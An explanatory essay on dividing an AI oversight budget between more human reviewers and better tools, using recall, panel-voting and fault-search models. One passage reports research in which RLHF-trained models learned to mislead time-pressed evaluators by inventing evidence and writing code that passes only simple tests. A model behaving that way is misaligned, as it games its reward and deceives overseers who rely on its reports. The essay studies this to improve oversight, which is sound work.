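# More Human Reviewers or Better Tools for Each Reviewer: How to Spend an Oversight Budget

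## What an oversight budget buys

Companies that build AI models, and many that only use them, pay people to check what the models produce. An oversight budget is the money and skilled time available for that checking. It can pay for more reviewers, who judge the output or look for faults in it, or for software that makes existing reviewers more effective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) uses the phrase "limited oversight budget" and illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. A user could tell how well the robot had done by inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. Training therefore has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which a robot can pass by pushing the mess under a rug. The paper suggests combining a few thorough inspections with many quick, imperfect ones.

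Suppose a team of ten people checks a chatbot's answers, and their manager has an extra $208,000 a year to spend. At $50 an hour, the median of 3,262 rates advertised on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* in December 2026, that covers the wages of two more full-time reviewers. The money could instead pay for an AI assistant that looks up evidence for each answer and shows it to the ten current reviewers.

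### The reviewers

Annotators grade or compare model outputs, usually in large numbers and at a few minutes apiece. Some of what they read comes from real conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Red-teamers attack a model, for instance by looking for a prompt that gets it to do something its makers trained it to refuse. Auditors examine a system, or the organisation behind it, against some standard. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a four-level scale of audit rigour on which every level above the lowest requires staff interviews and months of deep access. They propose adding an oral examination in which developers explain their own work to an independent auditor without AI help, and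 must stop that work if they can't explain it.

Much annotation is used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's preferences. Annotators read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the best one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the method's main attraction is that judging an answer is easier and cheaper than writing a good one. But annotators' mistakes also affect answers they never saw. If tired annotators tend to pick the longer text, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the language model learns to pad its answers.

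### Coverage, recall and precision

Each thing a reviewer judges is called an item. Suppose the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a week, 2,000 of them faulty, and each reviewer rates 25 answers an hour for 30 hours a week. These figures are invented except for the rating speed, which is realistic. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recorded 25.2 ratings an hour when 475 recruits checked single sentences written by Google's Gemini model.

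Ten reviewers then see 7,500 answers a week. Coverage, the share of all items that any reviewer looks at, is 7.5%. A random 7,500 will contain about 150 of the faulty answers, and if reviewers recognise 60% of the faults in front of them, they catch 90. Recall is the share of truly faulty items that the team catches, here 90 out of 2,000. With random sampling:

recall = coverage × chance of recognising a fault = 0.075 × 0.60 = 4.5%

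Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty. If the reviewers also wrongly flag 2% of the 7,350 sound answers they read, 147 false alarms join the 90 real catches, and precision is 38%. Because faults are rare in this stream, even a small error rate on sound answers produces more false alarms than real catches.

Adding two reviewers raises coverage to 9% and recall to 5.4%. This catches 18 more faults a week, at about $220 in wages per extra fault. An assistant for the existing ten reviewers would catch as many if it raised their chance of recognising a fault from 60% to 72% without slowing them down.

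### Two uses for people, three for tools

The new reviewers can also judge items that a colleague has already judged, so that each item gets a panel and the majority decides. The same 7,500 ratings cover 7,500 answers once or 2,500 answers three times. Panels improve accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a single rating matched the reference label 75.1% of the time on average, while the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, matched it 80.6% of the time, a gain of 5.5 percentage points for 5.5 times the work. The chatbot team would find fewer faults with panels of three, because coverage would fall to a third and no panel can triple a 60% chance of recognising a fault. Panels are more useful where each verdict matters a lot, as in a test set against which the team will measure everything else.

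Tools have three uses, and products often mix them.

The first is sorting the queue. Software scores all 100,000 answers by how suspicious they look, and reviewers start with the highest scores. If half of the faulty answers land in the top 7,500, reviewers see 1,000 faults instead of the 150 they saw in a random draw. At the same 60% catch rate, they find 600 of these, so recall rises from 4.5% to 30% while coverage stays the same. The formula above no longer holds because it assumed that reviewers pick answers at random.

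A tool can also help a reviewer judge. Assistance means software output, such as search results, a critique of the answer or a suggested verdict, shown to a reviewer who still makes the decision. It can raise the reviewer's chance of recognising a fault or the number of items reviewed per hour. It can also lower accuracy through over-reliance, which is when a reviewer accepts wrong output from the tool but would have done better alone.

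Lastly, the tool can decide alone. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI rater's verdict wherever its confidence was high and sent the remaining sentences to people. They call this hybridisation, as distinct from rater assistance. Routing is a broader term that covers choosing both who gives the verdict on an item and which items people see first. A tool that decides alone can reach every item at little cost, but its mistakes stay hidden unless somebody keeps checking a sample of its verdicts.

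### What each side costs

Wages are the most obvious cost of adding reviewers, and they vary widely. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At $400 an hour, the manager's $208,000 buys 520 hours, a quarter of one lawyer's working year. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 an hour for red-teaming roles open to US residents, with rates on individual platforms ranging from $50 to $150.

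The budget also pays for recruiting, training and quality control. Quality control usually means paying for ratings that add no coverage, either second opinions or checks on items with known answers. Employers can skimp on these expenses. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training time, inadequate training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure among the working conditions it covers. Reviewers who work under those conditions cost less per hour but quite possibly more for each fault they catch.

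A tool costs money to build, run, test and update, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checker shows. They had to train a model to split a sentence into claims, search the web and quote evidence. To run it as a rater, they sampled the model 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. Testing required 1,918 sentences with reliable reference labels from high-quality human raters, so part of a tool's cost is human time. Managers are most likely to forget the cost of updating. As the raters gained practice, even the most useful form of assistance stopped helping and the more leading forms did harm, although the software hadn't changed. A team that tested its assistant only at launch would have missed this.

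Spending on reviewers' wages grows roughly in proportion to the number of items they read. Most of a tool's cost comes before the first item, and each item after that adds little. The same tool can therefore be well worth its cost at 100,000 answers a week but not at 500.

### The last dollar on each side

Either purchase has diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar spent on it adds less. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this for training labels in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They fine-tuned a language model to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, using accurate labels at a notional $1 each and weak labels, generated by a much smaller model, at ten cents each. For each budget, they looked for the best mix of the two.

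| Budget | Accuracy of the trained model | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Each row has about four times the money of the row above. The first step up adds ten points of accuracy for an extra $48, and the last adds five points for an extra $3,072. The best mix of labels changes as the budget grows because the model learns most of what it can from weak labels fairly early, and after that, a dollar spent on accurate labels improves it more. The reasoning carries over to a review team, but the figures don't, because the prices are made up and the outcome is a classifier's accuracy.

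Write H(p, t) for the harm that a team prevents by spending p dollars on people and t dollars on tools. With a fixed total, the best split is the one at which

∂H/∂p = ∂H/∂t

or in words, the last dollar on each side prevents equal harm. If the last dollar on people prevents more, money should move from tools to people until the two are level. If they never level out, one side gets everything. The measure has to be harm, because a wrong opening time and a wrong drug dose both count as one fault.

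The same rule determines where reviewers should spend their hours. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who re-checks a reliable module and so has less time for the fragile one. When sampling to estimate results for several tasks, the last dollar spent on each task is equally useful if the number of labels for each is proportional to wσ/√c, where w is the task's importance, σ its spread and c its cost per label. This is called Neyman allocation. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to human labels that correct an AI's predictions, when nobody knows beforehand which tasks are hard for the AI. Its method learned the difficulties as the labels came in, and needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an even split for the same estimation error.

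Real purchases come in larger units than the calculus assumes. A manager can't buy a tenth of an assistant and so has to compare whole packages, including fixed costs. Reviewers and tools also affect each other's value. A good sorting tool makes an additional reviewer more valuable because it sends that reviewer suspicious answers, but a tool that decides most items on its own leaves a new reviewer less to do.

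### Quality per hour of human time

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that oversight can be treated as a matter of cost even for AI systems that could outthink their overseers. He thinks the central case is an AI that takes so many actions that nobody has time to understand them all, although a person could eventually understand any one of them. He considers this more central than the case people usually picture, an AI whose actions no human could understand. On this view, a tool helps by providing better oversight for the same human time, or equally good oversight for less.

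What reviewers catch depends on the budget per action. The chatbot team has 300 reviewer-hours for 100,000 answers, a little under 11 seconds each, while Jain and colleagues' raters needed more than two minutes for one sentence. At the chatbot team's pace, a fault that takes two minutes to see will get through, even if reviewers could understand it. Shlegeris expects that the first really dangerous systems won't be much smarter than people, so their worst actions would be detectable if the project spent its whole budget on checking them, which it won't. Delay matters too, since an AI agent may sit idle until someone approves a risky step.

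Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume alone threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output is beyond expert understanding. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a similar example of a contract several thousand pages long. An expert lawyer could check it, but only very slowly. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, the lawyer can check those lines quickly.

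Some items are too hard for unaided reviewers, however long they take. Shlegeris concedes that an action can be so subtle that checking it would cost more than the entire budget, which makes checking it impossible in practice. Casper and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can judge hard examples badly even with perfect information and extended time. An AI may also act on a statistical pattern that nobody can put into words, so there is no explanation to give the reviewer. In such cases, adding more unaided reviewers helps almost nothing, and any improvement has to come from tools.

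A tool is hard to test on questions that nobody can answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) proposed using tasks at which specialists succeed but ordinary people and the AI both fail, so that the specialists can supply the answers. In their trial, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working unaided. One of the two tests had a time limit, so giving people more time might also have produced some of that gain.

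Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" for both problems. Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making good use of limited human evaluation, while Bowman and colleagues define it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. Google DeepMind now calls the second problem "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues note, "scalable" can also refer to large numbers of inputs. The goal of amplified oversight is to make feedback on a single output as good as it would be if the person giving it understood all the AI's reasons for that output and could reflect without limit. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe it as letting weak overseers give good incentives to strong systems during training. An assistant that enabled a reviewer to judge one very hard answer correctly in three hours would count as successful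 amplified oversight, but the chatbot team would still have more than 90,000 unread answers a week.

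## Adding reviewers to the same item

A second opinion can make a verdict more reliable, but how much it helps depends mostly on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

### If reviewers err independently

Suppose every reviewer gives the right yes-or-no verdict with probability p, and one reviewer's mistakes have no bearing on another's. The majority of a panel of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

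p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.75 this comes to 84.4%. A panel of five needs at least three right verdicts:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is 89.6%. Nine reviewers reach 95.1% and twenty-one reach 99.4%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. According to his jury theorem, the majority of an ever larger panel approaches certainty if each member is right more than half the time. Below one half, adding members makes things worse. Five independent reviewers who are each right 40% of the time produce a right majority only 32% of the time.

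Reviewers who are barely better than a coin toss need enormous panels. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, uses the estimate

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

for the number of independent votes that brings the majority's error down to δ. To get down to one error in a thousand takes about 1,400 votes at p = 0.55 but only about 55 at p = 0.75. Training that lifted reviewers from 55% to 75% would therefore do as much as making the panel 25 times larger.

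### Why real panels gain less

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, panels averaging 5.5 fact-checkers raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the fact-checkers' errors had been independent, accuracy should have reached about 90%. Scoring may explain a little of the shortfall, since a tie always counted as "Inaccurate". More of it probably comes from sentences that most people get wrong.

In an invented set of sentences, each reviewer is right 87.5% of the time on four fifths of them. On the remaining fifth, each is right only 25% of the time, perhaps because a popular website repeats the error. The average is still 75%. A panel of five gets 98.4% of the ordinary sentences right but only 10.4% of the misleading ones, or 80.8% overall, which is close to the real result. Seven reviewers get 80.9%. With many more reviewers, accuracy falls back towards 80%, because the panel gets nearly all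 the ordinary sentences right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

*Odds Law* proves in general that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Such cases can arise even when reviewers are careful. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption holds only if the truth itself is the latest cause that all the votes share. In a courtroom, the jurors also share the evidence, and if it is misleading, a larger jury will be misled too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which even very large groups remain fallible, or in which a small group does best.

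### The effective number of independent opinions

Error correlation, written r, measures how strongly two reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same items. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose r is 0.25 and each reviewer is wrong a quarter of the time. If one reviewer is wrong about an item, the chance that the other is wrong too rises from 25% to 44%.

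Score each verdict 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of one score σ². The variance of the sum of n scores consists of n terms of σ², one per reviewer, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of reviewers. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average score:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent reviewers, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

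m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.25, five reviewers count as 2.5 independent reviewers, and twenty count as about 3.5. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at this r no panel counts as more than four. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they sample people in clusters, such as households on one street. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives similar limits for sources that estimate a quantity.

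The table below compares independent panels with correlated ones, for reviewers who are each right 75% of the time. The correlated accuracies come from a model used in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models. In this model, each item has its own chance of a right verdict, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The last column compares each row with the one above and assumes $2 per rating, the cost of a $50-an-hour reviewer who gives 25 ratings an hour.

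| Panel size | Right majority, r = 0 | Effective number, r = 0.25 | Right majority, r = 0.25 | Cost per extra right verdict, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 1 | 75.0% | – |
| 3 | 84.4% | 2 | 79.2% | $95 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 2.5 | 80.9% | $230 |
| 9 | 95.1% | 3 | 82.4% | $530 |
| 21 | 99.4% | 3.5 | 83.8% | $1,800 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 4 | 85.0% | – |

The effective number describes the variance of an average, so it only approximates the accuracy of a majority. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates majority accuracy from it with a bell-curve approximation, which gives 82% for five reviewers at r = 0.25. That is close to the 80.9% in the table, but *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the whole panel copies a single opinion on a random quarter of the items and everybody judges the rest independently. The error correlation is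 again 0.25, and the effective number still can't exceed four. Yet a panel of five is right 86% of the time, and a huge one almost 94%. Items that fool nearly everyone reduce accuracy more than occasional copying does, and a manager can't tell from r alone which is happening. Checking how often the panel is unanimously wrong would help.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, while a majority of independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their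 errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The benefit of voting varies a good deal across other AI panels. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the error rate of a majority vote among infinitely many models that are each right 80% of the time. With the correlations measured between open-weight models of different families, the vote would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as one model alone.

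People did better in Kohli's comparison. Ten human labels, drawn at random from a large pool for each item, were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels across three datasets, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison favors people, though, because it treated the majority choice of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so any mistake that most of them made was counted as correct.

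Lowering the correlation can be worth more than adding reviewers. If r falls from 0.25 to 0.125, a panel of five counts as 3.3 independent reviewers instead of 2.5, the same gain as tripling the panel to fifteen. Hiring people with different backgrounds might lower r, while giving them all the same tool can push it back up. Different backgrounds don't guarantee a lower r, though. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the seven that remained counted as just 1.9, because they tended to fail on the same hard items.

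### More items or more reviewers per item

People who build test sets commonly collect three to five ratings per item and keep the majority label. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that this is wasteful if the purpose is to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate.

Suppose the chatbot team is choosing between two programs that sort answers into faulty and sound. One is right 80% of the time and the other 81%, their mistakes are independent, and the team can afford 7,500 ratings from reviewers who are right 75% of the time. If the team gets one rating for each of 7,500 answers, it will pick the better program about 78% of the time. With three ratings for each of 2,500 answers, this falls to 73%, and with five ratings for each of 1,500 answers, to 71%.

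Wrong labels hurt both programs, so they shrink the measured gap between the two but on average don't reverse it. If a label is right with probability q, the expected gap shrinks to 2q − 1 times its true size, which is 0.5 times for single ratings and 0.69 times for panels of three. Panels therefore make the expected gap 1.375 times as large as single ratings do, but they leave the team with a third as many answers, which makes the random error √3, or about 1.73, times as large. Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best for any sufficiently large budget, and a computer search through billions of smaller cases supported the same rule.

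The rule can fail if the labels are biased in favour of the worse program, for instance because that program was trained on part of the test set, or if the items themselves are expensive to obtain. It also applies only to ranking the programs. Measured against labels that are 75% right, the two programs would score 65% and 65.5%, so a team that needs their actual accuracy has to get better labels or correct for the errors.

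Whether to add raters or items depends on what the team wants to measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google researchers Korn and Welty (2026) simulated thousands of ways to divide a rating budget, using real data on toxic comments, offensive language and chatbot safety. They concluded that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. But adding items helped more than adding raters when the goal was to check whether a model matches the majority verdict, much as Dorner and Hardt would expect. More raters per item were necessary only to capture the range of opinion. A comment that five out of nine people call toxic has the same majority label as one that all nine call toxic, and a single rating can't distinguish them. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct label and treat disagreement as noise, but a team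 that wants to know the range of opinion needs to measure that disagreement.

Both analyses treat each rating as if it came from a fresh person. In practice the same people rate many items, and a harsh reviewer is harsh on all of them. If K reviewers all rate the same N items, the variance of the average rating is

a/N + b/K + c/(NK)

where a stands for differences between items, b for differences between reviewers and c for the remaining noise. More items don't reduce b/K at all.

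Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, allowed for this by tracking who gave each rating. They simulated one model that matched human ratings and another with 30% of its responses randomly altered, then looked for the smallest budget that reliably told the two apart. One dataset has 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. When the simulation kept the same people across conversations, the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100 for a measure of how closely a model reproduces the spread of opinion. On social media comments rated in batches, the budget needed for majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, although one rating per comment remained the best choice. On the safety conversations, even majority-vote accuracy needed 40 ratings per conversation,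 so a team rating subjective qualities shouldn't assume that one rating per item is enough.

A panel doesn't need a fixed size either, since a team can keep collecting votes on an item until one side leads by two. With independent reviewers who are right 75% of the time, each pair of votes agrees on the right verdict with probability 9/16, agrees on the wrong one with probability 1/16, and otherwise cancels out. The final verdict is right 90% of the time after an average of 3.2 votes, slightly more accurate than a fixed panel of five. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) found in simulations that such rules work equally well when reviewers differ in skill, as long as their average accuracy stays the same. But the rules are sensitive to correlation between votes. When reviewers tended to repeat the previous vote, one side reached the required lead too soon, so the paper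 recommends hiding earlier votes or requiring a larger lead.

Adding votes may not be worthwhile for the hardest items. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, point out that if reliable people split almost evenly on an item, it can remain unsettled even after a lot of money is spent on it. After every vote, their method estimates where the next one could improve accuracy most. Items with an obvious answer get few extra votes, and on a tight budget it can make sense to set the most ambiguous ones aside.

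### Weighting reviewers by skill

A majority vote counts careful and careless reviewers equally. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 65% of the time, the majority of the three is right 83% of the time, so the team would do better to ask only the first. For independent reviewers and two equally likely answers, the best rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reviewer is right. The first reviewer's vote weighs 2.2 and the others' 0.6 each, so the two together can't outvote the first.

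Usually nobody knows these accuracies in advance. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates them without an answer key. It starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority verdict. It treats these labels as true and calculates how often each reviewer gives each answer to each kind of item, which also reveals habits such as flagging too much. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probable label of every item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. In simulations in *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013), a method of this family did almost as well as a rule that used every worker's true accuracy, provided that the workers were better than chance on average.

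Weighting helps less as panels grow, because the majority vote of a large panel is already reliable if its members err independently. In the simulated yes-or-no tasks in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), weighting had no advantage over a plain majority vote by the time each item had 14 workers.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because without an answer key the method can estimate skill only from agreement. If three of five reviewers have the same misconception, they will agree with each other, and the method may rate them as more skilled and give the other two less weight. For Kohli's nine AI judges, the Dawid and Skene method reached 70.7%, below the plain majority's 72.0%. Weighting each judge by accuracy on items with known answers reached only 72.2%. Such items are still useful for finding a careless reviewer, but reweighting can't produce a correct answer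 that no reviewer gave.

### Random and shared mistakes in training data

Training a model on the labels averages out some of the annotators' random errors. Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers and pick the worse one 25% of the time, at random. Over thousands of similar pairs, three quarters of the labels still favour the better answer, so a model that learns to predict the more common choice will learn the right preference, though it will need more examples than it would without the errors.

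This is why single labels are often enough for training too. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used 12,000 labels either to label 12,000 examples once or to label 4,000 examples three times. Single labels gave better results for every model and task they tried. On detecting offensive language, for example, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority labels. They also tried labelling 10,000 examples once, training a model on them, and using the other 2,000 labels to label the 1,000 examples that the model fitted worst twice more. This method scored 81.6 on detecting offensive language. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 59.1, compared with 58.7 for single labels.

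Labeling the same item more than once becomes worthwhile when labels are very noisy. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits with randomly corrupted labels. The more noise they added, the more valuable it became to label the same picture again instead of labeling a new one. At very high noise levels, the network didn't learn at all from single labels.

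A mistake that most annotators make doesn't average out. If 80% of them prefer an answer with an invented quotation to a plainer answer that is true, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of that 80%, and the language model still learns to invent quotations.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human verdicts. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The training raised their approval rate by 6 percentage points but barely improved the model's accuracy. They accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the training. The researchers reported that the model had learned to cherry-pick or make up supporting evidence.

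The same researchers also trained a model to write programs. Evaluators in a pilot had typically checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, while an evaluator's verdict and the truth had a correlation of only 0.49. If the evaluators' verdicts had been related only through the truth, they would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The evaluators evidently shared habits as well, so adding more evaluators with those habits would have led to approval of many of the same faulty programs.

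*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, interprets the result as an abrupt switch in behaviour. On this account, training on a flawed reward can make a model switch to a different behaviour, in this case persuasive but unsound argument, because it earns the highest reward.

Later work casts doubt on how much of this happens in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the original study's code. In the question-answering runs, the model saw only the beginning of most stories and the reward model saw none of the story, so the training could reward little except persuasive wording. After they fixed one of these experiments, accuracy rose along with the reward. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human approval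 creates an incentive to mislead. The original team replied that evaluators short of time can't check a long text either, and that the setup was meant to reflect this.

The size of the effect in normal training is therefore uncertain. But much of the accuracy that Chandna and colleagues recovered came from giving both models the whole story, and extra labels from judges who hadn't read it would not have replaced that.

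## Adding people or tools to the search for unknown faults

Annotators judge items that somebody else has picked out, while red-teamers and auditors look for faults that nobody has listed, such as an unwanted behavior that a model learned by accident. Only one searcher, not a majority, needs to find a fault and be able to demonstrate it, so a team's success depends on the chance that at least one member finds it.

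### The share of faults that a team finds

Let p be the chance that one searcher finds a given fault. The chance of missing it is then 1 − p. If n people search separately, and nobody's success depends on anyone else's, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected share of faults that the team finds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer (1993) tested this formula in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. A usability problem is anything in a program's interface that makes it harder to use. Experimenters had watched people use some of the 11 interfaces in the study, and evaluators had inspected the others on their own. The formula fitted the data well, with an average p of 0.31. At that value, five people find about 84% of the problems.

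A fault that has survived several rounds of testing is probably much harder to find. The table shows what happens if p is 0.05 or 0.01.

| Searchers | p = 0.31 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 84% | 23% | 5% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 54% | 14% |
| 75 | 100% | 98% | 53% |

The next person to join a team of n adds p(1 − p)ⁿ of all the faults, where p is the chance that one person finds a given fault. At p = 0.31, the first person finds 31% and the sixth adds less than 5%. At p = 0.01, the first finds 1% and the sixteenth still adds 0.86%. Returns therefore diminish early for common faults and very late for rare ones, although each person finds few of the rare ones.

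When to stop adding people or tools depends on what a missed fault would cost, as well as on how many more faults the addition is likely to find. For a medium-sized software project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that the ratio of benefit to cost was highest with four evaluations, but that each further evaluation was worth its cost up to the sixteenth.

### Five times the people or five times the chance

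Suppose each of fifteen red-teamers has a probability p = 0.01 of finding any given fault. Together they will find 14% of the faults on average. A team five times as large would find 53%, and the original fifteen would find 54% if they had a tool that raised p to 0.05.

The two results are so close because (1 − p)ⁿ is roughly e^(−np) when p is small, so the result depends almost entirely on the product np, which is 0.75 in both cases. For more common faults, the tool does better. At p = 0.15, ten people find 80%, while two people with a fivefold tool find 94%. Multiplying p by k is always at least as good as multiplying n by k, as long as kp is at most 1.

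For rare faults, then, the choice depends on price. If each red-teamer works for 40 hours at $90 an hour, the median AITraining.jobs gives for such roles, sixty more of them cost $216,000. A tool that raises p fivefold is the better purchase if it costs less than that. If the team tests four models a year, hiring costs $864,000 a year, but the team can reuse the tool if it still works on the newer models.

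### Faults that the tool can't reveal

All this assumes that the tool helps with every fault. Suppose it raises p from 0.01 to 0.05 for 60% of the faults but can't reveal the other 40%, and that people who have it look only where it points. Fifteen people with the tool find 32% of all faults and seventy-five find 59%, but adding more people can't raise the share above 60%. The same problem limits the effective number of opinions on a panel, except that here the searchers share a blind spot instead of a wrong answer.

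A mixed team does better. If 35 of the 75 use the tool and the other 40 search without it, they find 67%, compared with 59% if everyone uses it and 53% if nobody does. For this kind of work, making even a good tool compulsory is probably a mistake.

People without the right knowledge can also reach a ceiling, beyond which adding more of them finds no new faults. Three groups in Nielsen and Landauer's data inspected the same telephone banking system, which had 16 known problems. The fitted p was 0.21 for people with no training in usability, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for specialists who also knew about that kind of interface. The fitted curve levelled off at 12 problems for the untrained group and at 16 for both groups of specialists. On these fits, three of the best-qualified evaluators would find about 15 problems, more than any number of untrained evaluators would find. The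 fits tend to underestimate totals, so the untrained group's ceiling may have been higher than 12.

Hidden faults also spoil estimates of how many remain. Nielsen and Landauer showed how to estimate p and the total number of faults, N, from two searches:

p = 2 − (found by two) / (found by one)

N = (found by one) / p

Suppose a chatbot has 100 faults, half of them easy to find (p = 0.5) and half hard (p = 0.02). On average, one searcher finds 26 and two find 39.5. From these results, the formulas give a p of 0.48 and a total of 54 faults. The team would believe it had found nearly three quarters of the faults when it had missed more than 60 of the 100, because faults that hardly anyone can find have almost no effect on the data. One warning sign is a long list of faults that only one person found. When 15 people tried an office software package, 76 of the 145 problems were each found by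 only one person, which Nielsen and Landauer took as a sign that more remained.

### Code inspectors and bug hunters

An experiment on professional programmers contradicted the formula's prediction that a larger team finds more defects. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covered 88 inspections of new code over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, which made telephone equipment. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, and sometimes had two teams inspect the same code. Reviewers read the code alone and then met to agree on a list of defects.

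Teams of two found more defects per line than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two, even though effort rose with the number of reviewers. Duplicate finds don't explain this, because the median overlap between team members' finds was zero. With so little overlap, the formula predicts that teams of four would find almost twice as much as teams of two.

Porter and colleagues thought the meetings were part of the reason. Members of large and small teams did equally well when reading alone, but the larger teams rejected more of the suspected defects when they met, possibly including real ones. Reviewers first noticed 30% of all defects in meetings, but larger meetings produced no more of these discoveries than smaller ones. Meeting size can't fully explain the result, because two separate pairs did no better than one pair. The results also varied a great deal, and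 Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, concluded that factors other than team structure must have affected them. With so much variation and only 13 inspections by four-person teams, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate gain from the third and fourth reviewers.

In a bug-bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to look for security flaws in its software and pays the first person to report each one. The participants work without meetings. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 such programmes on the HackerOne website. The number of bugs found grew as the number of participants to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many participants found about 2.14 times as many bugs.

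According to the formula, doubling the number of searchers can at most double the number of finds. Something else must have contributed to the difference between programmes; large or carelessly written products may well attract more people and also contain more bugs. The exponent therefore shouldn't be read as the return on recruiting one more person.

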